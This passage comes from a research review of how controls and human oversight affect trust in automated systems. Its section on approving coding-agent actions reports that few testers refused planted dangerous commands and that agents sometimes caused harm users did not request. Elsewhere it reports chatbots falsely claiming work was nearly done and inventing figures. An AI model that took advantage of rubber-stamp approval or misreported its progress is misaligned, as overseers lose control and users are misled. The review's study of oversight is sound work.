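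This doesn't overturn the 2020 finding, because if corrections really lower trust by 0.45 standard deviations, an experiment with 107 people would miss the effect a little over a third of the time. It doesn't confirm the finding either, especially since some of the data are the same. The evidence that correcting errors lowers trust therefore comes mainly from one experiment with 153 people.

Participants in all four groups, including those who had only marked photographs as right or wrong, thought the system became less accurate over the three rounds, although its accuracy never changed. Seeing repeated obvious errors may be enough to lower people's opinion of a system, as it did for those who watched the statistical model make forecasts in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. Having to fix the errors may strengthen the effect somewhat.

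### Feedback on a matter of opinion

The other two experiments used a task with more room for personal judgment. Software classified short excerpts from textbooks as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that had contributed most to its answer. The classifier was real this time, but the researchers had sabotaged it, for example by making it treat "hardware" as a sign of a history book. Participants reviewed three rounds of 15 excerpts, and the software classified 80% of each round correctly.

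The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three levels of feedback. The first group reviewed the software's answers for what they believed was quality control. The second corrected wrong answers and rated how relevant the five words were. The third did the same and also chose a better list of words, putting the most important first. The second and third groups believed the software was learning from them between rounds.

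The first text experiment showed everyone the excerpts in the same order. The second varied the order, in case the excerpts in the last round had happened to make the software look good. It also recruited computing students instead of online workers.

| | Photographs | Text, fixed order | Text, varied order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 | 144 | 94 |
| Effect of feedback type on estimated accuracy | p = 0.050 | p = 0.389 | p = 0.422 |
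| Effect of feedback type on stated trust | Not significant | p = 0.431 | p = 0.226 |
| Estimated accuracy over the three rounds | Fell | Rose | Rose |
| True accuracy over the three rounds | Constant | Constant | Constant |

Detailed feedback did not significantly lower trust or estimated accuracy in either text experiment. It didn't raise them either. (The figures for the trust test in the last experiment imply that it covered 104 people, so it seems to include ten whom the researchers had excluded for inattention.)

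People also believed that the software was improving. The group that gave no feedback perceived the same improvement, although nobody had told them to expect any. The belief therefore can't be explained by illusory control, in which people see the progress they hope for because they think they are teaching the software.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that participants came to accept the software's way of reasoning as they saw more of its highlighted words. This is plausible but untested. The order of the excerpts may also have contributed to the apparent improvement, which was much smaller once the order varied. Differences between rounds accounted for about 17% of the variation in estimates in the first text experiment and 4.5% in the second.

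The researchers conclude that correcting objective errors makes people distrust a system, while giving subjective feedback does not. The evidence for this contrast is thin. None of the three 2026 experiments found a significant effect of feedback on trust, so the contrast depends on comparing the text results with those from 2020. A significant effect in one experiment but not in another doesn't establish that the effects differ, especially when the second has only about 30 to 50 people in each group.

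The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differed in more than subjectivity. The highlighted words explained the software's answers, while a box around a face gives no explanation. The text task was also partly objective, because each excerpt came from either a history book or a computing book, and people in both feedback groups had to correct the software when it chose the wrong one. If correcting objective errors were enough to lower trust, these groups should have trusted the software less than the group that gave no feedback. But changing "history" to "computer science" takes very little effort, so these results are compatible with the idea that laborious corrections lower trust.

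### Appealing a moderation decision

Unlike participants in the photograph experiments, people who appeal a social media platform's decision have something personal at stake, because the platform has removed something they posted or restricted their account. An appeal also gives them "voice", a chance to state their case, which can make a procedure seem fairer even if it comes too late to change the outcome.

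Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested several ways of appealing unfavourable moderation decisions in a large online experiment, comparing them with having no appeal. They measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy people thought the decisions were, and how much control people felt they had. None of the appeal designs improved these perceptions.

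Most surprisingly, appeals did not make people feel more in control, even though giving people some control is much of the point of an appeal. Trust in the decision did not rise either, but the experiment can't show how felt control affects trust, because the appeals may have failed to give people a sense of control.

In her dissertation, Vaccaro compares this result with the earlier finding that feed settings increased satisfaction whether or not they worked. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns satisfaction and the other trust. The users' circumstances also differ. Someone who moves a popularity slider is browsing posts they may already enjoy, while someone who files an appeal has just received an unfavorable decision and is waiting to hear whether the platform will reverse it.

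People's written appeals suggest another reason. Vaccaro and colleagues found that participants contested the decision itself, but also the aims of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the system as a whole. Reversing one decision on appeal can't satisfy someone who thinks software should not be making such decisions. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* that any moderation process will face doubts about its legitimacy because people disagree about the outcomes.

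An appeal can succeed without giving people influence over the system. For example, Facebook once required people to use their real names, and its software suspended Native American users with names such as Lone Hill. One of them, Lance Brown Eyes, got his name back. But *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes how many users appealed individual decisions without changing the automated system that made them. Facebook changed its process only after the community went to the press. Although Brown Eyes had control over his own case, he had good reason not to trust the system's later decisions.

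As an alternative, these researchers explored contestability, which means designing a system so that the people it affects can help shape how it makes decisions. They held nine workshops with 33 people from groups that moderation had often harmed, namely artists, LGBTQ+ users and people of colour. Participants wanted better representation, better communication and more compassion from platforms. The workshops produced ideas but didn't test whether any of them would increase trust. The paper cites an experiment with an algorithm for distributing goods, in which letting people contest the results made the process seem fairer, apparently because it helped them see that no distribution could satisfy everyone, rather than because they got what they asked for.

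Alternatively, people may value an appeal only if they expect a person to read it. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) therefore predicts that applicants will value a right of appeal more when a human already takes part in the hiring decision than when AI decides alone. Vaccaro notes that users call for humans to review automated decisions.

Appeals to a human do not always get a reply, though. *AppealMod* (2023) describes a system that asks people banned from an online community to put more work into their appeals. Moderators replied to 80% of the appeals completed under this system, compared with 60% under the usual process. Some of the increase may have come from people with weak cases giving up before finishing. The researchers suggest that a better chance of a reply could make the process seem fairer, but note that extra barriers can make it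 seem less fair. The reply rates do not directly measure users' trust.

### User input to decision tools

Tools that advise people on a decision are a closer match for the forecasting experiments, because the user has to decide what to do with the advice. One type, called a concept bottleneck model, identifies features that a person can understand and then works out its answer from them. In a bird-identification tool, for example, the features might be wing colour and beak shape. If the tool gets the beak shape wrong, the user can correct it and see whether the answer changes. The user has real influence over that particular answer, but it works through the tool's reasoning.

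*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) found no detectable increase in trust from letting people correct an AI tool's reasoning. It compared stated trust among people using three forms of AI support, one of them interactive, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.187). Some people with the interactive version may never have used its controls, which would hide any benefit, but excluding participants who had not interacted still left no significant difference in overall trust (p = 0.133). One of the eight questionnaire items did then differ between the groups, but not between the interactive version and its non-interactive counterpart (p = 0.872). This second comparison is also less reliable, because people chose whether to use the controls.

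Other research on workplace tools focuses more on explaining a tool to its users than on letting them influence it. In *How Algorithm Complexity Drives the Effects on Use of Advice*, Haubitz et al. describe a tool that recommends how many spare parts to keep in stock, which planners use in more than 80 country organisations of an equipment manufacturer. The company explained the tool's principles to planners, hoping they would follow its recommendations more closely. This leaves open whether planners would follow a tool more closely if they had helped to configure it.

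People may also rely more on a system when someone else has influenced it. MIT Sloan summarises research in which employees were more likely to accept an algorithm's recommendations if respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it. Acceptance is a measure of reliance, and these employees had no control over the algorithm themselves. They may have assumed that their colleagues would have fixed or rejected a bad tool, which would be a sensible reason to rely on it. In the same research, showing people how the model worked made them less likely to accept its recommendations. The summary suggests that people who can see how an algorithm works may overestimate how well they understand it, which could make them too confident in overruling it.

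### Why adjusting a forecast may be different

In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were much more willing to use a model when they could adjust its forecasts, while correcting a face detector's boxes made people think less of it. The results differ partly because the forecasting studies mainly measured whether people chose to use the model, while the face experiments measured how good people thought the detector was. Someone could think a face detector is poor and still prefer a version that lets them fix its mistakes. Participants in the face experiments didn't have that choice, so we don't know whether those who trusted the detector less would also have been less willing to use it.

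Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to subjectivity. They argue that people react well to feedback that makes a system behave more as they would like, and badly to feedback that merely repairs its mistakes. They place the adjustable forecasts in the first category. But a student's score on a maths test is as objective as the location of a face. The tasks differ instead in whether the user can see the right answer. A missing box around a face is obvious, whereas someone who changes a forecast from the 55th percentile to the 57th doesn't know whether the model was wrong. They can therefore believe they have improved the forecast without ever seeing an error.

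Subjectivity is a better explanation for systems that serve personal tastes. In one experiment that the 2026 paper describes, people used a tool that recommended academic papers, and some could adjust how much weight it gave to different sources of recommendations. Those people judged the same recommendations to be more relevant than people without that control did. A user who moves such a slider is stating a preference, and no error draws their attention. The popularity slider on a feed is similar. If this distinction is right, illusory control should raise people's opinion of a system most where they can't easily check its output, which is also where they are least able to notice that the control does nothing.

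Effort and incentives may also matter. In the forecasting experiments, people could change a forecast by typing a number or leave the model's figure alone, and better forecasts could earn them a larger bonus. Participants who corrected the face detector had to fix every error they found, in up to 90 photographs, and their corrections were for the system's benefit. The text experiments paid online workers a fixed amount, so the workers had a reason to finish quickly and gained nothing from better software.

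Changing one output also differs from teaching a system. Someone who adjusts a forecast gets exactly the forecast they asked for, but correcting a training example may never bring a benefit, and the person has reason to be disappointed if the same kind of error returns. According to the 2026 paper, earlier research found that people whose feedback had no visible effect could become more frustrated than people who could not give feedback. Yet the face experiments offer little support for the idea that disappointment caused the lower trust. In 2020, people who made corrections trusted the system less even when it seemed to learn from them, and in 2026, whether people thought it was learning made no significant difference.

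That leaves effort and attention to errors as the more likely causes, though no experiment has separated them. Researchers could do so by adapting the forecasting task to reveal each student's true score straight after the model's forecast. One group would then look at the error, a second would type in the correct score, and a third would type in an unrelated number that took just as long. The second group should end up with the lowest opinion of the model if attention is responsible, but the third should be equally critical if effort is.

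Honeycutt and colleagues proposed avoiding the problem by having systems learn from people's behavior, such as which search results they click, without asking them to point out mistakes. This would be the reverse of illusory control, because people would influence the system without necessarily knowing it. They would also have no sense of control, and the researchers warn that such a system can narrow what it shows people over time.

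In all of the 2020 and 2026 experiments, people in the feedback groups had to give feedback on every item. Most products make feedback optional, which could change the effect. People who report an error only when it bothers them will do less work and may feel more in control. But they may also be less satisfied to begin with, as with feed settings.

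## Studies of chatbots, AI agents and human approval

People tell a chatbot what they want by typing prompts, and many chatbots also let them save standing instructions or turn on a memory of past conversations. Users of AI agents, which take actions such as running code or sending messages, can often approve or refuse each action. Unlike the shuffling slider, these controls usually affect what the system does. But a user can change an answer without improving it, and an approval step doesn't prevent harm if the user would approve a harmful action too.

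### Interactive tools and confidence in one's own ability

The clearest causal evidence on felt control over generative AI comes from Croom's (2025) University of Washington dissertation, *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*. Croom ran three randomised experiments with FinGPT, a fictional assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model to answer questions about companies' earnings reports. Croom expected that people who felt in control of the tool's output would confuse its ability with their own and take credit for some of its work.

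In the first experiment, 264 accounting students read reports from two companies and had five minutes to answer five questions about each. Some typed questions to FinGPT and watched its replies appear word by word. Others saw a fixed page showing the same questions and matching answers, and the rest worked without FinGPT. Croom then asked everyone how well they could answer similar questions about another company without outside help.

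In the second experiment, all 120 students typed their own questions, but the less interactive version took 30 seconds to reply, showed one reply at a time and included information that the student hadn't asked for. The third experiment used the original comparison again, with 389 online workers who had invested in shares. They considered a single company and answered either complex questions that required interpretation or simple ones that only required looking up a figure.

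| Experiment | Rating, from 1 to 11 | Interactive tool | Less interactive tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Felt control over the tool's responses | 6.76 | 4.83 |
| 1 | Own ability without help | 6.69 | 6.22 |
| 2 | Felt control over the tool's responses | 6.63 | 5.07 |
| 2 | Own ability without help | 6.66 | 6.13 |
| 3 | Felt control over the tool's responses | 6.22 | 4.54 |
| 3, complex questions | Own ability without help | 6.51 | 6.06 |
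| 3, simple questions | Own ability without help | 6.04 | 6.56 |

Interactivity clearly made people feel more in control. That feeling was partly accurate, because they chose what to ask and when. But Croom had instructed FinGPT to steer questions about anything else back to the same few topics, so users had little influence over what information they received.

The effect on self-rated ability is less certain. Croom used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. With two-tailed tests, the p-values would be about 0.07 and 0.10 in the first two experiments and 0.20 for the complex questions in the third. These three similar differences are more convincing together than separately, but the difference for simple questions was about as large and in the opposite direction. Croom had predicted a weaker effect for simple questions, because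 people can answer them unaided and so have less of the tool's ability to claim as their own, but this doesn't explain a reversal.

Croom also dropped 18 students from the first experiment because they didn't use FinGPT. The test statistics imply that this left 76 students in the interactive group and 103 in the fixed-page group, so most of the 18 had probably been in the interactive group, where using the tool meant typing. If they were less confident than their classmates, dropping them raised the interactive group's average confidence.

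At the end of the first experiment, students took a ten-question quiz about the two companies. Those with the interactive tool got 6.05 right on average, compared with 6.65 for those with the fixed page and 4.62 for those without FinGPT. Greater learning therefore can't explain why the interactive group rated themselves more highly. They may have learned less because typing took up time, although the gap remained when Croom adjusted for how many of the original questions they had answered. The quiz didn't test the ability students had rated, which was analysing a new report unaided.

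The evidence that this confidence affects investment is weak. In the third experiment, Croom predicted that interactivity would make people more willing to invest when the questions were complex, but its effect was about the same for simple ones (p = 0.991 for the difference). A statistical model linked interactivity to willingness to invest through people's confidence in their ability to evaluate the company. But participants rated their willingness to invest before they rated that ability, so those who liked the company may have felt surer of their judgment as a result.

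The results of all three experiments concern people's confidence in themselves, not their trust in the tool. People in the sham AI experiments expected to do better with help, whereas Croom's participants afterwards thought they could do better without it. Someone who takes credit for a tool's work may not realise how much they rely on it, and a questionnaire about trust would not detect that reliance.

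### What regular users say about control

Researchers can interview people who have used chatbots for months, but interviews can't establish what caused those people's beliefs. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. Participants recorded video diaries and then gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, funded the research, and Google sells one of the chatbots participants used.

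Most participants said AI had made them more able to shape their own lives. This feeling is broader than a feeling of control over a chatbot's answers, and it differs from the sense of agency that psychologists measure with key presses and tones. Participants credited AI with faster work, clearer thinking, better relationships and, in one case, the repair of a door. People with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains and used chatbots for the most sensitive matters.

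These gains seemed to matter more to participants than errors did. One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot. A medical student also kept using a chatbot after it gave him a made-up figure in investment advice. He explained, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Continued use is therefore a poor measure of trust.

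This tolerance of errors is less common than the sample suggests, because the researchers recruited only daily users and so missed anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad mistake. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory and people could feel more capable while losing skills.

Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) asked more directly about trust and control in *Generative Confidants*. They collected diaries, chat transcripts and interviews from 24 people, mostly young and based in the UK, who used generative AI for emotional support at least weekly. Seventeen described learning to shape the AI's replies as part of coming to trust it. One liked her chatbot because "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond".

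Twenty-one of the 24 interviewees described their own control over conversations, such as having to lead them. Many concluded that the user is mainly responsible when something goes wrong, much as people in the feed experiments blamed themselves for unexpected posts. But most took the question to be about users in general and might have answered differently about harm to themselves.

These users felt in control of the chatbot, and they were cautious about it as well as trusting. Most said they judged for themselves whether a reply was valid, and half worried that the chatbot told people what they wanted to hear. If it does, someone who rewords a question until the chatbot agrees with them has real control over the answer, but the agreement is no longer evidence that they are right.

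An experiment on government services shows that perceived control and trust can also move in opposite directions. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had people in the UK read descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions, some of which involved AI. Descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency raised trust in government but lowered perceived control. Trust and perceived control both fell sharply when the descriptions stressed that AI's decisions were hard to understand, reverse or challenge. These effects are causal, but the services were imagined, readers could not steer them, and the experiment measured trust in government rather than in the AI.

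### How well instructions and memory steer a model

Users who think they have trained a chatbot may be right, but a standing instruction gives them control only if it changes what the model does. An instruction to answer in correct English, for example, would almost always appear to work but would give the user hardly any control.

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *SEQUOR* by removing instructions that models usually satisfy without being asked. They gave 11 models the remaining instructions, such as avoiding pronouns, then had simulated users ask 50 questions in a row. The models' accuracy in following a single instruction fell by 26% on average between the first reply and the last. It fell by 38% when the models received three instructions at the start, and by 63% when the instructions arrived one at a time. Replacing an old instruction with a new one brought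 accuracy back to its starting level.

The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12% with a single instruction. Anyone can download the other ten models. None of the 11 was among the strongest available by late 2026, so the size of the decline may be out of date. The pattern still shows how an illusion of control could arise, because a user who checks the first few replies and sees the instruction working has little reason to check the fiftieth.

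Programmers leave standing instructions for coding agents in a file that the agents read at the start of each session. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) matched 621 versions of such files to 6,541 code changes that agents made in real projects, and checked automatically whether the changes complied. Agents complied more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those that agents followed consistently and those they almost never followed.

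That split may look sharper than it is, because an instruction that applied to only one change had to count as either always or never followed. The results also include instructions that agents would have satisfied anyway, so the results don't directly measure the programmer's control. Voria and colleagues describe earlier research by Gloaguen and others that gives better evidence of control. In that research, agents used tools far more often when the file named them, but the files changed the agents' success at their tasks only slightly and raised costs by about 20%. As in the forecasting experiments, people could change what the system did more easily than they could improve the result.

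*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that these files provide no confirmation that an agent has followed the rules in them, so programmers may not notice a missed instruction unless they add separate checks.

Memory features are meant to give users a different kind of control, since the assistant learns what they want without being told each time. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could learn when a user wants them to ask a question, seek confirmation or act alone. Four simulated users reacted to each agent's behaviour in 99 sessions over four simulated months, but never stated their preferences outright. Agents with memory systems that searched past conversations for relevant passages did no better than agents with no memory. A system that kept notes in files did better, but it applied preferences where they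 didn't belong, for example by treating personal matters like work. Even when agents had the right preference available, they often fell back on their default behaviour.

Stating a preference works better than leaving a model to infer it. In *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), models read six months of simulated conversations and chose which of five replies suited the user's current preferences. Some users had been through an event that changed what they wanted, such as becoming a chief executive, and models too often chose the reply that suited the user's old preference. The best of 25 models was right 52.8% of the time. The questions were harder than most a real assistant would face, because the researchers kept only those that five other models got wrong without the conversations. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models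 by 11 to 22 percentage points.

These tests used simulated users or records of code, so they can't show how much control real people thought they had. The interviews show that some users feel they have trained their chatbot, but nobody checked how closely the chatbots followed those users' instructions. Researchers could test this directly by asking people to predict how often their own assistant will follow a saved instruction over the next month, then counting how often it does.

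### Approving an agent's actions

An approval request seems to give a user a veto over everything an agent does. Refusing a command does stop it from running, but the veto is useful only if people refuse the right commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the coding agent's requests to take an action. These users weren't necessarily careless, because most requests were probably for safe commands that a careful reviewer would also approve.

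The company tested whether people notice a dangerous command by giving coding work in a test environment to 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

The testers' control over the dangerous command, measured as contingency, was only 0.136 out of 1, assuming nothing else would have stopped it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so the protection the buttons gave fell by more than two-thirds even though the buttons looked the same throughout.

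Testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer protecting real work. Anthropic also published these results to support a product change that replaced most approval requests with an automated checker. The checker blocked 89.0% of the same dangerous commands. Testers refused only six that it allowed, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%.

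The company also compared real-world sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated checker. Users chose which to use, and may have chosen differently for different work, so this comparison doesn't show that the checker caused the difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

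People are more willing to reject an agent's plan than its request to take a single action. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of single-action requests. Plans come up less often and concern things users have opinions about, such as how to approach a task. However, a rejected plan didn't necessarily contain a mistake, because the user may just have preferred another approach.

Earlier data from the same company suggest that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters,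 rather than approving every action.

That is a reasonable aim, but the interruption figures don't show that users achieved it. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody counted the harmful actions that users failed to interrupt. The people who reached 750 sessions may also have supervised differently from the start.

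These figures show that approval can become a formality, but they don't establish illusory control, because neither report says how much users expected to catch. Some users clearly don't find approval requests reassuring, since a quarter of interactive sessions began with them switched off. Researchers could ask testers beforehand how many dangerous commands out of ten they expect to stop. Testers who said nine and then stopped one or two would be overestimating their control.

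### Whether required oversight protects anyone

Governments often respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to review them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can make matters worse. He first cites evidence that people are poor at this kind of review, because they miss an algorithm's mistakes and sometimes overrule it when it is right.

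Green argues that a policy gives false reassurance if reviewers can't do what it expects of them. An agency can justify adopting a flawed or contested tool by saying that a person makes the final decision, which makes the tool seem legitimate without fixing it. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who accepted its output.

The illusion of control can also affect people who don't use the tool. A reviewer with two minutes per case may know that they can't check the tool's work, while managers, judges and the public believe that someone is in control. Asking reviewers how much control they feel would not reveal this mistaken belief.

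Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. He doesn't conclude that agencies should let the algorithm decide alone. The public could then review the agency's case before it adopts the tool. By this reasoning, Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is the kind of test that should come before anyone relies on human approval.

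The main reply is that reviewers do poorly because they work in poor conditions, which designers and employers can improve. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied how people oversee AI agents in a computational biology laboratory. They identify four components of effective oversight, including knowing the system's capabilities and limits and being able to observe it well enough. Someone who receives dozens of brief requests in the middle of other work may lack both. The higher rejection rate for plans gives the reply some support, since it shows that the same users don't approve everything automatically.

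Green could accept all of this, because his proposal leaves room for oversight that works. The remaining dispute is over who has to prove that it works, and when. Regulators who assume that better training and interfaces will make reviewers effective may approve a tool whose reviewers still miss most errors. But requiring proof first may delay a tool that, even with weak oversight, would have outperformed the people it assists.

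Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act classes some systems used in hiring, education and policing as high-risk. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the context and how independently the system acts.

Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The article requires the system to enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

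These requirements address several of the reply's conditions, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A provider could supply clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and still have reviewers who refuse only 14% of dangerous actions. A regulator could object that such a system fails because the article uses the word "effectively", but would need to measure what reviewers catch, since the presence of the controls doesn't show whether the oversight is effective.

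Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. A second reviewer helps most when the two work independently. Even then, two reviewers who each caught errors at the rate of Anthropic's testers would together catch about 25% of them.

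## Audits and court cases about settings in deployed services

Anthropic could test human approval by planting dangerous commands because it runs Claude Code. Outside researchers can't plant anything in a social media feed, so they test its settings with an audit. They set up accounts with the same viewing history, use a control such as a "Not interested" button on some, and compare what the platform then recommends to each group. The difference measures actual control, much like ΔP.

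Audits need a comparison group because feeds change on their own. In one YouTube audit, the share of homepage recommendations on a topic rose by about a third in accounts that only refreshed the page. Someone pressing a button that did nothing would have seen the same rise and might have concluded that the button made things worse.

Some auditors write software to run fake accounts, known as sock puppets, which can be identical except for the control being tested. Others ask real users to install a browser extension and donate their data. Real users behave more naturally, but they also search, subscribe and watch other things during the test, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of one button.

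### YouTube's feedback buttons

The largest audit of these buttons, Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022), used real accounts. Ricks and McCrosky collected data from 22,722 volunteers, covering more than 567 million videos. A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to the volunteers' YouTube recommendations. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons, chosen at random, in the background.

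The researchers counted a later recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the same person had rejected. Research assistants and a machine learning model judged the resemblance. Even the best button, "Don't recommend channel", prevented only 43% of bad recommendations. One user's watch history included a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch. The user removed it, but was still getting recommendations for similar stories of medical mishaps three months later.

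Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published these results alongside a petition to YouTube and concluded in its summary that the controls don't work. In its data, however, every button prevented some unwanted recommendations.

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) got a much better result for one of the same buttons. In August 2022 they ran 140 sock puppets, each of which watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics. Each account then used a single method 40 times to try to get rid of the topic. A control group only refreshed the homepage.

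The table compares the two audits. Its last column shows how effective each button seemed to people who had used it, according to Liu and colleagues' survey of 300 US adults.

| Button | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) | Users' rating, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 4.10 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 3.76 |
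| Dislike | 12% | 45% | 2.52 |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 3.42 |

By the end of the sock-puppet test, the unwanted topic averaged 3.5% of homepage recommendations for accounts that had used "Not interested", compared with 34% for accounts that had only refreshed the page. Actual control over whether a recommendation avoided the topic, measured as the difference between these proportions, was therefore about 0.3. Each topic's figure comes from only 50 recommendations, ten for each of five accounts, so the percentages are uncertain.

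Both audits' findings about "Not interested" could be correct. The sock puppets pressed it whenever they saw the topic on the homepage, and watched nothing else. Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever annoyed them, then kept using YouTube and may have watched videos similar to those they had rejected. Mozilla counted videos resembling a particular rejected video, while the sock-puppet audit counted videos on a whole topic. Users can probably clear a topic from the homepage by rejecting it persistently, but occasional clicks do much less.

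None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations that appear beside a video. But Liu and colleagues collected these recommendations only while playing a video on the unwanted topic, when suggestions on the same topic are to be expected. The result doesn't show that the topic would keep appearing beside unrelated videos.

The survey doesn't suggest that people overrate these buttons. About 44% of respondents didn't know that "Not interested" existed. Those who had used the buttons rated "Don't recommend channel" highest, although it was less effective than "Not interested" in the sock-puppet test. They may have judged it only on whether it removed the chosen channel's videos, which it mostly did. After the sock puppets used it, videos from blocked channels made up at most 2% of their homepage recommendations, and nearly all the remaining videos on the topic came from other channels.

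Mozilla also surveyed more than 2,700 people. According to DataEthics.eu's *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective*, 39.3% felt that the controls had no effect on their recommendations. The buttons did have some effect, so these people underestimated their control.

Both surveys measured perceived control, but neither shows whether offering the buttons made people trust YouTube's recommendations more. An audit using sock puppets can't show this either, because they have no trust to measure. To find out, researchers would need to hide the buttons from a random group of real users and compare how much users with and without the buttons trusted and followed the recommendations.

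### TikTok's "Not Interested" button

TikTok users have long complained that the app's "Not Interested" button does nothing. Mashable's *TikTok doesn't seem to care if I'm 'not interested'* (2022) quotes a Reddit user who deleted the app, removed their SIM card and finally reset their phone to escape an unwanted topic. TikTok referred Mashable to a 2019 post that describes the button as "for curating videos to your taste". Users can't tell from that wording whether pressing the button applies to one video, its creator or the whole topic.

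In *Your 'Not Interested' Button Is Lying to Your Users*, Scott retells a later Mashable report by a journalist who pressed the button for years to avoid videos about weight-loss drugs. She also changed every relevant setting she could find, but months later she was still seeing ads for Wegovy. Scott concludes that the button affects only how the algorithm scores a single video. One person's experience can't establish that, because we don't know what she would have seen without pressing the button. TikTok also has separate settings for ad topics, so the ads are weak evidence of how the button affects ordinary videos.

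Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested the button with a method that comes close to showing what would have happened if it had not been pressed. They had an account watch videos on a topic, intercepted the data the app sent to TikTok, and replayed it from new accounts. TikTok then treated these clones as though they had watched the same videos. In a check with four clones, the share of cooking videos in each clone's feed was statistically indistinguishable from that in the original account's feed.

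In a first experiment, the researchers built up a history of watching cooking videos on cloned accounts, then ran each account through 200 more videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped past it, and 4.75% for accounts that marked it "Not Interested". The 4.75% share did not differ significantly from the share for accounts with no history of watching cooking videos.

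About ten presses of the button per account therefore had a large effect. They did so even though the accounts watched each cooking video before rejecting it, and watching a video normally brings more like it. But someone who expected to see no more cooking videos would still have seen one in about every 20 videos. Kaplan and colleagues point out that a control can have a statistically clear effect and still disappoint its users.

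The main experiment covered three topics, cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each. After expressing disinterest in a topic for 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching it. The researchers called it a relapse if such an account then saw significantly more of the topic than a matched account that was still rejecting it.

| Topic | Runs in which the button beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after using the button |
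|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

According to Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?*, rejected topics may reappear within minutes once people stop pressing the "Not Interested" button. This understates the button's effect, because the accounts that relapsed had also started watching the topic again. In ten of the 15 runs that used the button, watching the topic again did not cause a relapse.

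Whether a relapse is a failure depends on what the user wants. Someone who has regained an interest in cooking will want the feed to show it again, but someone trying to give up sports betting may want the old instruction to keep applying, especially when they weaken and watch a betting video. TikTok's button doesn't let users specify which they want.

Audits have their own weaknesses. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier sock-puppet studies, which took roughly nine person-months. It found that the situation had changed significantly after three years, and that small choices, such as a slightly different topic, could alter the results. TikTok's data on the accounts suggested that its recommender may have ignored some of their likes and follows. If a platform ignores a sock puppet's clicks, an auditor could wrongly conclude that a working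 button does nothing. Such an error can't explain the main result of the 2026 audit, which found a large effect.

### Telling a feed in words what to show

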